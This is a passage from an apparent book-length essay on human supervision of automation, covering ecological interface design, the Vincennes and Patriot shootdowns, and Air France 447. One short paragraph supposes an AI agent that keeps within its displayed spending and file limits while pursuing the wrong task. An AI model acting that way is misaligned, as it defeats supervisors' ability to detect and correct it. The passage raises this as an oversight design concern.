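Familiar rules can also mislead, as when the operators at Three Mile Island relied on the pressurizer level. Vicente and Rasmussen call this a procedural trap, a new situation in which people apply their usual rules but the rules don't work as they usually do. They mistakenly describe the pressurizer as mostly full of steam when it was full of water, but this doesn't affect their point.

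Their method has a design principle for each kind of behaviour. To support skill, the interface should let operators act directly on the objects on the screen, for instance by dragging a valve setting with a mouse. To support rules, each visual cue should correspond to one constraint of the process, so that someone who responds to the cue out of habit is still responding to the true state of the plant. To support reasoning, the display should lay out the abstraction hierarchy, so that operators don't have to keep a network of causes in their heads. At Three Mile Island, the principle for rules would have required a display on which the crew could see that the reactor water had reached its boiling point. The researcher Beltracchi had designed such a display for nuclear plants, which plots the water's temperature against its entropy.

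### A leaking tank in numbers

Suppose the tank is well insulated and holds 1,000 kg of water at 50°C. Cold water enters at 20°C, and customers draw off 2.0 kg of hot water per second. One automatic controller adjusts the inflow to keep the level steady, and another adjusts the heater to keep the temperature steady. Heating 1 kg of water by 1°C takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so the heater supplies 2.0 × 4.2 × 30 = 252 kilowatts.

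The tank then begins to leak 0.5 kg per second. The controllers compensate by raising the inflow to 2.5 kg per second and the heater power to 2.5 × 4.2 × 30 = 315 kilowatts. On a page of separate readings, the operator would see the values in the fourth column below. The last column gives the readings when customers use more water and nothing leaks.

| Reading | Alarm limits | Before the leak | With the leak | Higher demand, no leak |
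|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow (kg/s) | 1.0 to 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Outflow (kg/s) | 1.0 to 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Water in tank (kg) | 800 to 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Temperature (°C) | 45 to 55 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Heater power (kW) | 100 to 450 | 252 | 315 | 315 |

No alarm sounds, because every reading is within its limits. The inflow and the heater power have risen, but they rise just as much when demand goes up. The page contains enough information to detect the leak if the operator thinks to compare the inflow with the outflow.

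An ecological display draws this comparison. One horizontal bar above the tank shows the inflow, another below it shows the outflow, and a line joins their ends. The line is vertical when the flows are equal. During the leak the upper bar is 2.5 units long and the lower bar 2.0, so the line slants. The mass balance is

rate of change of water in the tank = inflow − outflow.

The right-hand side is 0.5, which means the tank should be gaining 30 kg a minute. But the level next to the slanting line is not moving, so the mass balance does not hold.

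A second pair of bars shows energy, measured relative to the incoming cold water. The heater adds 315 kilowatts, while the water leaving the outlet carries away 2.0 × 4.2 × 30 = 252 kilowatts. The tank should be storing the difference, but its level and temperature are steady. The missing 63 kilowatts is exactly what 0.5 kg per second of water at 50°C would carry away. An operator who sees both balances broken by matching amounts has good reason to suspect a leak, even if no designer listed leaks as a fault.

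### The DURESS experiments

The first test of the method used DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a computer simulation of a process with two reservoirs. Participants used two displays. One showed only the component settings and the variables that the operator had to control. The other also showed the functional variables from the higher levels of the hierarchy.

Some participants were experts in the theory of such processes and others were novices. They watched the simulation for only 25 to 30 seconds at a time, then recalled the final value of each variable and diagnosed the state of the system. In some trials the process ran normally, in some it had a single fault, and in others the variables changed in ways that broke the laws of physics. Participants had one session to get used to each display, with no training in diagnosis and no feedback.

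Diagnosis was better with the fuller display, mainly among the experts. People who remembered the functional variables accurately also tended to diagnose accurately, but memory for the physical variables was not significantly related to diagnosis. Memory was worse when the process broke the laws of physics, although the display looked the same, which suggests that people used their understanding of the process to remember what they saw. Vicente and Rasmussen treated these results as preliminary support for ecological interface design. The fuller display both added quantities and arranged them differently, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the arrangement. The participants also only watched the process and never had to run it.

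*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a later experiment that was closer to real work. Over six months, people operated DURESS II, a new version of the simulator, using either an ecological display or a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. They started the process up, adjusted it, shut it down and handled routine and non-routine faults.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

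Many laboratory studies had already found benefits from ecological interface design, but in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) wrote that the evidence was still too thin to judge the method for nuclear plants. They tested it in Halden, Norway, on a full-scale simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor, with six licensed crews from the plant it reproduced. Each crew had one operator for the reactor and one for the turbine side. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern six turbine operators.

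Each operator used three types of display. The traditional type was a computer version of the plant's original wall panels. The advanced type kept the same diagrams but added small trend graphs and some graphics that combined several variables. The ecological type showed balances of mass and energy. Alarms appeared the same way in all three.

Each crew went through six scenarios, three with faults that the plant's owners had anticipated and the written procedures could resolve, and three with faults outside the procedures. In each scenario, the crew monitored for five to ten minutes before the first alarm, then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with the disturbance. Experts had listed the best actions in advance, and one of them awarded 0 to 3 points for each action while watching the operators. The researchers then adjusted the scores statistically for how difficult the operators had found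 the work.

The ecological displays led to clearly better scores during monitoring before the first alarm in scenarios with unanticipated faults, but made little difference in the other situations. The interaction between display, scenario and phase was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12 percent of the variance. Averaged over all conditions, the type of display had no significant effect.

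Catherine Burns, one of the study's researchers, and her colleagues analysed the operators' situation awareness. They too found that the ecological displays had an advantage over the traditional ones when operators couldn't rely on procedures, but not when procedures were available. They recommended combining ecological displays with task-specific ones. Kwok (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, drew a more cautious conclusion from tests of the displays with six crews from the same plant, Forsmark 3 in Sweden. Operators new to the displays had situation awareness comparable to that of operators using traditional indicators, and Kwok expected it to improve with more training.

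The better monitoring is encouraging because supervisors have the most time to prevent harm in the period before any alarm sounds. The advanced displays did not produce the same benefit, so modern graphics alone probably do not explain it. But each average rests on only six scores, and the scoring expert could presumably see which display was in use. The ecological displays also did not help once operators had to deal with an unanticipated fault, although the theory predicts that they should. The crews had about seven hours of training, which may have been too little to prepare them for such a fault.

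Other tests had broadly similar results. Greg Jamieson, a co-author of the nuclear study, had earlier tested an ecological display with professional operators in a full-scale petrochemical simulator, and Lau and colleagues report that his results agreed with many of the laboratory findings. *The effect of display type on process control performance* (2009), a Finnish study, found that ecological displays supported fast detection and thinking in terms of functions. The operators had not fully mastered these displays after brief training, and the researchers recommended giving operators several kinds of display because different situations call for different information.

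### Missing and faulty sensors

In most of these experiments, researchers assumed that every measurement the display needed was available and correct. Reising (1999) examined what happens when measurements are missing or wrong, in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*. He and Penelope Sanderson compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, giving each either the fullest set of sensors or a barely adequate one.

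People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the full set of sensors. With the minimal set, performance fell with both displays, but it fell much more with the ecological one. It was then slightly worse than with the conventional diagram, though this difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an ecological display depends more on its sensors than a conventional one does, and weaker evidence that it can be worse.

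This can happen with the tank if its outlet has no flow meter. The software can calculate the outflow as the inflow minus the rate of change of the stored water. During the leak, it calculates 2.5 − 0 = 2.5 kg per second and draws two bars of equal length. The energy bars also match, because 2.5 × 4.2 × 30 = 315. The calculation assumes that the mass balance holds, so its result can't reveal that the balance is broken. The tank looks healthy to an operator, whereas a blank space on a page of separate readings would at least show that the outflow hasn't been measured.

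A faulty meter can cause the opposite error. If customers are drawing 2.5 kg per second but the outlet meter is stuck at 2.0, every reading matches the leak column in the table. Both balances look broken, and the operator looks for a leak that does not exist. To tell this fault from a leak, the operator needs independent evidence, such as a second meter or a look at the floor under the tank. A fault in the inflow meter is easier to recognise. If it reads 2.5 when the true flow is 2.0, the mass balance breaks but the energy balance holds, since the heater still supplies 252 kilowatts.

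Calculated quantities also spread and enlarge small errors. If each flow meter can be off by 2 percent, the readings of 2.5 and 2.0 can be wrong by 0.05 and 0.04. Their difference of 0.5 can then be wrong by 0.09, or 18 percent, and an operator could not distinguish a leak of 0.05 kg per second from measurement error. An outlet thermometer that reads 53°C instead of 50°C is 6 percent too high. The energy calculation uses the rise above 20°C, which becomes 33 degrees instead of 30, so the calculated energy flow is 10 percent too high. A faulty sensor affects every shape on the ecological display that uses its reading, whereas on a page of separate readings it affects only one number.

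Vicente and Rasmussen named noisy and missing measurements among the limits of their method and cited psychological evidence that makes the problem more serious. When Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people diagrams of possible faults with some categories left out, both novices and technical experts tended to overlook those categories. In a study of management decisions, people given an incomplete diagram did worse than people given none. A display that appears to represent the whole process may therefore discourage operators from thinking about what it omits. Designers can reduce this risk by marking which values are measured and which are calculated, and by adding sensors where a calculation would hide a fault.

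At Three Mile Island, an ecological display could have shown that the water was boiling, but showing the water balance would have required measurements that the plant lacked. Software that treated the valve as closed when its power went off would have shown the wrong balance.

### Cost, adoption and systems without physical laws

To build an abstraction hierarchy, designers must understand the plant well enough to write down its constraints, which is a large undertaking for a whole power station. The researchers at Halden limited their displays to the turbine side, and operators used the traditional displays for everything else. By 2008 the nuclear industry had not widely adopted the method, and Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Ecological Interface Design in the Nuclear Domain*, blamed the shortage of tests in realistic settings. Larger studies would need many more licensed operators,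 who are hard to recruit. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed applications of the method since 1992 and found that designers use it in different ways, so a good result for one ecological display is limited evidence for another.

It is less clear how far the method extends beyond physical processes. Vicente and Rasmussen argued that it can use any constraints that designers can describe. Their early example was a library search system, built on similar ideas, that users liked very much. Its popularity is weak evidence about safety, because nothing in a library search is comparable to an unnoticed leak.

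Air traffic control is closer to the supervision of autonomous systems. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) applied the method to software that advises controllers on how to keep aircraft apart. Unreliable data can make this advice wrong, so they used an ecological display, the solution space diagram, to help controllers diagnose faulty advice. The diagram shows which speeds and headings would bring an aircraft into conflict with others, so a controller can check the advice against it without following the software's calculations.

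This works because aircraft movement follows known geometry. A driverless car also has physical limits, such as its stopping distance, but no conservation law can reveal that its software has misclassified a pedestrian. A designer could display an AI agent's limits on spending or on the files it may change. The agent could stay within these while pursuing the wrong task, so its supervisor would also need evidence of its goals and reasons.

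## Air defence: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

A radar can measure an aircraft's position and speed but not its pilot's intentions. Air defence crews have to infer those, often within a few minutes and now with some help from computers. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with 290 people on board, after the cruiser's crew mistook it for an attacking fighter. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and using a civilian transponder code. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after their computers classified the aircraft as missiles.

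### The seven minutes of Flight 655

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry into the shootdown, and his superiors' comments on them. Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers, displays and missiles. Commanders had warned of Iranian attacks over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. At 10:13 a.m. local time, Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late and heading towards the ship.

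The first mistake was about the aircraft's identity. A transponder answers a radar query with a code in a particular mode. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner answered with Mode III code 6760 throughout the flight. But about three minutes after take-off, the ship's identification supervisor saw Mode II code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14.

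He had read the code on a separate device that received replies from one area at a time. This area did not move with the aircraft he had selected, and for almost 90 seconds he left it near the airport while the airliner flew away. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, and that atmospheric conditions that day could have carried it to the ship. Aegis itself never linked a Mode II code to the airliner, but another crew member then labelled the airliner "F-14" on the large screens the senior officers used.

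Vincennes sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress frequency. One officer in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directed the ship in combat, jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had intended to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, who kept the officers informed over a voice circuit, began to report that it was descending. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later.

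| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 6,160 feet, Mode III code 6760 | Mode II code 1100, possible F-14 |
| 22 | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (one operator); 7,700 feet (another) |
| 12 | 12,370 feet, 380 knots | A drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10, at missile launch | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | 10,000 feet and falling (one operator); 7,800 feet (another) |
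| 8, at impact | 13,500 feet, 383 knots | 7,000 feet, at a distance of 6 miles |

The recorded altitude rose from 11,230 to 12,950 feet between 16 and 10 miles, a climb of almost 290 feet per mile, while the coordinator was reporting a descent of about 1,000 feet per mile. Analysts judged the quality of the recordings excellent, and witnesses on the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, confirmed both the climb and the civilian code. Some of Vincennes's crew were also reading the altitude correctly. The ship's successive radio warnings gave it as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet.

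One supervisor remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet at a range of 6 miles. It did pass through that altitude, but 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea. This may explain the false memory, but not the reports of a descent that the captain heard before he fired. The ship's own report that day also put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that it had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts.

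### What the displays made difficult

To see an aircraft's altitude, an operator had to select the aircraft and read a number on a small screen at the console. A single reading, such as 12,370 feet, did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so the operator had to remember an earlier reading and subtract. In his comments on Fogarty's report, Crowe suggested that the large screens should show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The lack of this information helps explain how someone could glance at the altitude and still believe a false report of a descent, but it does not explain how anyone could have read 7,800 feet while the console showed more than 12,000.

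Fogarty proposed that the crew had confused range with altitude. From about 15 miles, the coordinator called out updates at every opportunity on an overloaded voice circuit. If he gave only the range, listeners might have heard "twelve, eleven, ten" as altitudes in thousands of feet, or he might himself have confused the two numbers on his screen. Anyone who mistook range in miles for altitude in thousands of feet would perceive a descent of exactly 1,000 feet per mile, which closely matches the reported descent. The coordinator's memory of 10,000 feet at 10 miles also fits. But the confusion doesn't account for the operators who remembered much lower altitudes.

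The information was also spread over several screens. Four large screens showed each aircraft's position, course, speed and label, but could not show its altitude in real time, so the officers could see the wrong label, "F-14", more easily than the altitude that might have made them doubt it. The airway appeared as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was less than four miles from the centre, well within its airway, but Rogers thought this was unusual for an airliner.

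Rogers had set his own display to follow the gunboats and relied on the air-warfare officer beside him for everything else. A small screen directly in front of that officer would have shown the increasing altitude. The officer, who also had to talk to headquarters by radio, passed on the reports of a descent without checking them. He later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them."

### Reassigned track numbers

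A different explanation is that somebody looked up the wrong aircraft. Aegis gives every aircraft it follows a track number, and ships exchange these numbers over a data link. Vincennes first reported the airliner as 4474, but the system then adopted 4131, the number Sides had given it. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history published by the US Navy, the computer reassigned 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards its aircraft carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

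Cox presents this as fact, but the idea comes from Dotterway's 1992 thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, which used data from Rogers and his crew. Roberts (1992) compares the various accounts in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* and treats the idea as one possible explanation among several.

Fogarty's timeline contains some support for this explanation. At 10:22 an operator on Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a jet 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots. The identification supervisor later remembered the approaching aircraft's speed as 445 knots, though the airliner was flying at only about 380. The close match suggests that the crew may have mixed the distant jet's figures into their discussion of the airliner.

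The timing fits the mistaken-lookup explanation less well. Track 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, so it was gone by about 10:23:45. According to Crowe, the coordinator began reporting a descent just after that. A mistaken lookup could have given the crew the idea of a fast, descending aircraft, but it could hardly have supplied the repeated updates in the last half-minute. Fogarty also found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 on the data link, though someone could still have asked for the airliner under its old number.

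### Expectation and stress

The rival explanation is that the crew perceived what they expected. Fogarty brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical corps because the testimony differed so much from the recordings. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that the coordinator, once convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment". Conditions in the room were bad, and by the end the coordinator was shouting. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other threw books and equipment to the floor.

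Rogers rejected this explanation. According to Roberts, Rogers quoted the medical team as finding it "highly implausible" that five people at five consoles would misread their displays in the same way. The quotation comes from Rogers's own book, and he had an obvious interest in the matter. The objection also assumes that the five people reached their conclusions separately. Crowe noted that this was unclear, and many of the operators were listening to the same voice circuits. One confident false report could have influenced what several people noticed and later remembered.

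Another episode is more direct evidence that expectation shaped what the crew saw. At about 20 miles, Rogers ordered his crew to point a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft. The report includes a recollection that the aircraft then appeared to veer towards the American frigate Montgomery, but its recorded course changed by no more than a degree or two. Sides had already pointed a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft, since a fighter would probably have detected the radar and reacted. When the aircraft did not react, the captain of Sides, David Carlson, concluded that it was an airliner. He assumed that Vincennes had better information than he did, so he did not transmit his assessment.

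The crew of Sides had less advanced equipment than the crew of Vincennes and understood the situation better. This is not a controlled comparison, because the ships also differed in both of the ways that matter here. Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner's final track number was the one Sides had used from the start. Either explanation would therefore predict its success.

The recordings establish the flight path and the transponder code beyond reasonable doubt, but not which mechanism misled the crew. Technicians could not extract data from the display system, so nobody knows what the captain and the air-warfare officer had selected on their consoles, and the ship did not tape its internal voice circuits. Both explanations could also be true, since a wrong number could have led the crew to believe the aircraft was descending and expectation could have sustained that belief. The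 Mode II identification was the first mistake and has the clearest explanation.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably didn't determine Rogers's decision to fire, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and Rogers had very little time. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. But those data couldn't prove that the aircraft was harmless, because Aegis was not designed to recognise aircraft types and Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and routes.

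### The TADMUS display

When Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci released Fogarty's findings, he announced changes to how Aegis ships displayed critical information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Office of Naval Research also began a longer programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace it both to Vincennes and to the frigate Stark, which an Iraqi aircraft hit by mistake in 1987 before the crew had defended the ship. A display that only made crews slower to fire would have reduced the risk of shooting down another airliner but increased the risk of failing to stop a real attack.

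*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, by Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, explains the reasoning behind a prototype with six modules. One plotted the selected aircraft's altitude against its distance, along with its past path and the range of the weapons involved. Flight 655 would have appeared as a rising line, so an operator could have seen that it was climbing without having to remember earlier altitudes or subtract them. Another module listed the evidence for and against an aircraft being a threat, and the assumptions each conclusion required. For Flight 655, it would have shown the Mode II reply and the lack of a radio response as evidence of a threat, and the climb and the civilian code as evidence against.

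Hutchins and Kowalski, in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe a laboratory where the researchers tested naval officers on six networked workstations that simulated consoles in a ship's combat information centre. The researchers first measured how officers performed with the existing displays. The scenarios were peacekeeping operations close to shore, with many contacts and unclear intentions. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, concluded from these tests that the systems then in use did not serve even experienced decision makers well, which makes it harder to blame the Vincennes crew alone.

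TADMUS researchers later reported that the prototype display and a separate training programme each improved performance under stress. The results are encouraging and came from realistic tasks, but the display's designers also evaluated it, and no laboratory could reproduce the danger that the Vincennes crew believed they faced. The display also depended on correct identification. If an operator had entered the misattributed Mode II code, the display would have listed it as evidence of a threat.

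### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Its computer classifies each track from measurements such as speed, altitude and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, an operator decides whether to engage a target. In automatic mode, the computer engages unless the operator stops it. Ballistic missiles arrive so quickly that crews used automatic mode against them in both Gulf wars, and did so successfully. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) report in *The Human Side of Automation* that this also led to an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, which they attribute to misclassified tracks.

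On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed they were the target. They had about a minute to decide. A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for this kind of missile were very broad. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery had no communications link to its headquarters, which might have known that a friendly aircraft was there. The board thought the computer would probably have changed its classification if the battery's crew had waited.

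On 2 April, after the system reported a ballistic missile, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Less is public about what this crew could see, so the Tornado shootdown is the better case for examining what a supervisor could have done.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked an independent means of identification, such as a transponder reply or a call from headquarters, and a good measure of how often the label "missile" was wrong. Suppose that 10,000 friendly aircraft and 10 enemy missiles come within a battery's range during a war, and that the computer recognises every missile but misidentifies one aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. It will report 20 missiles, 10 of which are friendly aircraft. An operator who accepts every report will therefore be wrong half the time, even though the computer is right about 99.9 percent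 of the aircraft.

### Supervising a classification

Hawley and colleagues of the Army Research Laboratory argue that automation had changed the Patriot operator's job without anyone working out what the new job required. Earlier crews detected a target, judged it and fired. Patriot operators increasingly supervised a computer that did these things. The researchers describe this change with a ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied supervisory control. At the fifth level, the computer suggests an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. At the sixth, the computer carries out the action unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. Switching Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic mode is roughly a move from the fifth level to the sixth.

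A veto is useful only if the operator has grounds for using it. Hawley and colleagues warn that supervisors lose those grounds through the out-of-the-loop problem and because their skills decay when they stop practising the judgments they are supposed to check. An operator who doubts the computer would then have to overrule it with less information and less practice than earlier operators had, while believing that a missile may be seconds away. Accepting the computer's classification can then be reasonable, even if the classification is wrong.

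The researchers do not recommend a return to manual control, because modern missiles are too fast for it. They want designers to plan the supervisor's role from the start and the Army to select and train people for it. Their report reviews earlier research and applies it to air defence. It makes a persuasive case that the Patriot crews had a nearly impossible task, but because it does not include an experiment with such crews, it does not establish why each crew accepted the label it was given.

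The Vincennes and Patriot cases therefore need different remedies. The Vincennes crew misreported an altitude that the computer had recorded correctly, so a display that made the climb obvious could have corrected them. The Patriot computer itself misclassified the Tornado as a missile, and displaying that label more clearly would have made the error more convincing. Supervisors in such cases need to see the measurements separately from the label, with some indication of how well the two match. They also need at least one source of evidence that does not depend on the classification, which for the Tornado could have been a working transponder or a telephone line to headquarters.

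## Air France 447, 2009, and crews who monitor automation

Unlike the Patriot crews, who had to judge a computer that was still working, airline pilots whose automation stops must immediately take over the job they have been watching it do. This happened on 1 June 2009 to the crew of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

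Search teams found the wreck almost two years later, 3,900 metres down. The flight data recorder still held about 1,300 parameters, which the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, used to reconstruct the flight in its *Final Report* (2012).

### The last minutes of the flight

A Pitot probe is a forward-facing tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air. Computers compare this with the pressure of the surrounding air and calculate the speed from the difference. If ice blocks the tube, the difference shrinks and the calculated speed drops, however fast the aircraft is flying.

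The captain had left to rest at 2:02 a.m. (Coordinated Universal Time), leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05 the measured speeds dropped and the autopilot disconnected. The less experienced co-pilot took the controls and pulled the nose up abruptly. The blocked probes had also lowered the altitude reading by about 300 feet, so he may have been trying to regain height that the aircraft had not lost.

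The loss of valid speeds also changed the flight control law, the rules by which computers translate stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, meaning that it loses much of its lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. The limit prevents a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law, which now applied, removes this protection and leaves pilots with only a warning.

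The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The other co-pilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend, but his colleague only made the climb less steep.

| Time | Altitude and movement | Angle of attack | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 35,000 feet, level | Normal for cruise | Two fragments in the next nine seconds |
| 2:10:51 | 37,500 feet, climbing | About 6° | Begins to sound continuously |
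| Soon after 2:11 | 38,000 feet, the highest point | 16° | Sounding |
| About 2:11:45 | 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet a minute | Above 40° | Stops after 54 seconds |
| About 2:12:17 | Below 31,500 feet; the pilot lowers the nose | Decreasing, but still above 35° | Starts again |
| 2:14:28 | Impact, falling at 10,912 feet a minute | About 61° (calculated) | Has restarted ten times since 2:11:45 |

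The captain returned at 2:11:42, seconds before the warning stopped. None of the three pilots ever mentioned it.

The crew lacked good data at first. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds. The monitoring co-pilot then switched his colleague's display to a different source, which was still blocked, just as the original source was about to recover. But from about 2:11:06 all three displayed speeds were valid and agreed at 185 knots, and they remained valid for roughly half a minute. Missing data can explain the initial confusion better than why the crew kept the nose up.

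### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

The A330's stall warning sounds when the highest valid angle of attack exceeds a threshold. The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work, so if all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat every angle-of-attack reading as invalid and the warning stops. The designers meant this rule to prevent false alarms, but they had not provided for an aircraft falling so steeply, with its nose up, that its measured speed dropped below 60 knots in flight.

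Suppose the angle of attack is 42 degrees and the measured speed is 55 knots. The stall warning is silent because the readings are treated as invalid. The pilot lowers the nose, the angle falls to 38 degrees and the measured speed rises to 65 knots. The readings become valid again and the warning sounds, although the aircraft is now slightly closer to recovery. If the pilot pulls the nose back up, the warning stops. Anyone who takes silence to mean safety will conclude that lowering the nose causes the stall. The operators at Three Mile Island made a similar inference when they took an unlit lamp to mean that a valve was closed.

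This sequence began on Flight 447 at about 2:12:17, when the pilot lowered the nose and the warning returned. The BEA found that on two later occasions the warning coincided with his pulling the nose up. He may have been reacting to the sound, but he never explained his actions, so the recordings cannot confirm this. The investigators were more confident that the warning's repeated stops and starts confused the captain, who had not seen how the stall began.

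The rule cannot explain the stall, because the warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without the crew responding correctly. A less obvious fault may have weakened their trust in the warning. Its threshold depends on the Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound), and the blocked probes made the measured Mach number far too low. This raised the threshold to about 10 degrees and cut off the first two warnings after 0.9 and 0.4 seconds. With correct speeds, the second would have lasted about two seconds longer. The monitoring co-pilot asked "What is that?", possibly about these brief warnings.

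An altitude alert competed with the stall warning for the crew's attention. It sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the start of the continuous stall warning. This was not an alarm flood, but research that the BEA cites suggests that people under heavy workload can fail to notice a sound that conflicts with what they see.

### Angle of attack and the flight director

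The A330 did not display the angle of attack directly. Pilots could see the pitch, the angle of the nose above the horizon, but in level flight with the wings level

angle of attack = pitch − flight path angle,

where the flight path angle is negative in a descent. The same relation holds in a climb or a descent. At the last recorded moment the pitch was 16 degrees and the aircraft was moving forwards at 107 knots over the ground. Its descent rate of 10,912 feet a minute is also about 108 knots, so, ignoring wind, it was moving downwards at 45 degrees. The angle of attack was therefore about 16 − (−45) = 61 degrees. A pitch of 16 degrees would normally suggest a climb, and the crew had to combine it with other readings to recognise the stall.

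The flight director showed them more directly what to do. Its two crossbars on the main display indicate how to steer along a calculated path. The bars disappear when the computers lack enough valid data and return automatically when two sources agree, unless a pilot has switched them off. On Flight 447 they returned several times. At 2:10:26 they reappeared with a target climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and from 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 the target was 1,400 feet a minute. The flight director therefore indicated a climb for 49 of the 54 seconds of continuous stall warning.

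How closely he followed it is uncertain. The recorder stored whether the bars were visible but not where they were, so investigators had to calculate their positions. The headline of AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) goes further than the evidence. The BEA thought it likely that he tried to follow the bars, but on average he held the nose slightly higher than they indicated.

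### Maintenance messages that reached the ground

While the crew struggled, the aircraft automatically sent fault messages to the airline over ACARS, a text data link, to help mechanics prepare repairs. The messages could show that speed measurements disagreed and that systems had stopped working, but they did not include the pilot's inputs or the angle of attack, so nobody could have diagnosed the stall from them.

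Even specialists with months to study the messages misread one. They took a fault in the flight path display as evidence that the crew had selected a particular display mode, but the flight recorder later proved that the crew had not. The system also waited up to a minute to group related faults before sending them. The aircraft hit the sea during one of these waits, so the system never sent the last fault message.

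A link to air traffic control would hardly have been faster. The crew had tried three times to log on to the system at Dakar, but it rejected them because flight plan data was missing. When the BEA and the system's manufacturer simulated a working connection, the controller received a report of a change in altitude at 2:10, but the warning that the aircraft was not at its assigned altitude came at 2:17, more than two minutes after the crash. Better data on the ground could have started the search sooner, but to save the aircraft, someone would have had to recognise the stall and reach the crew within about a minute.

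### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the crew's predicament 26 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automating a process can add to its human operators' problems instead of removing them. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people monitor poorly when almost nothing happens, and they lose manual skills they rarely use. When they do take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than in normal operation. The most reliable automation gives operators the least practice, so it may require the greatest investment in training.

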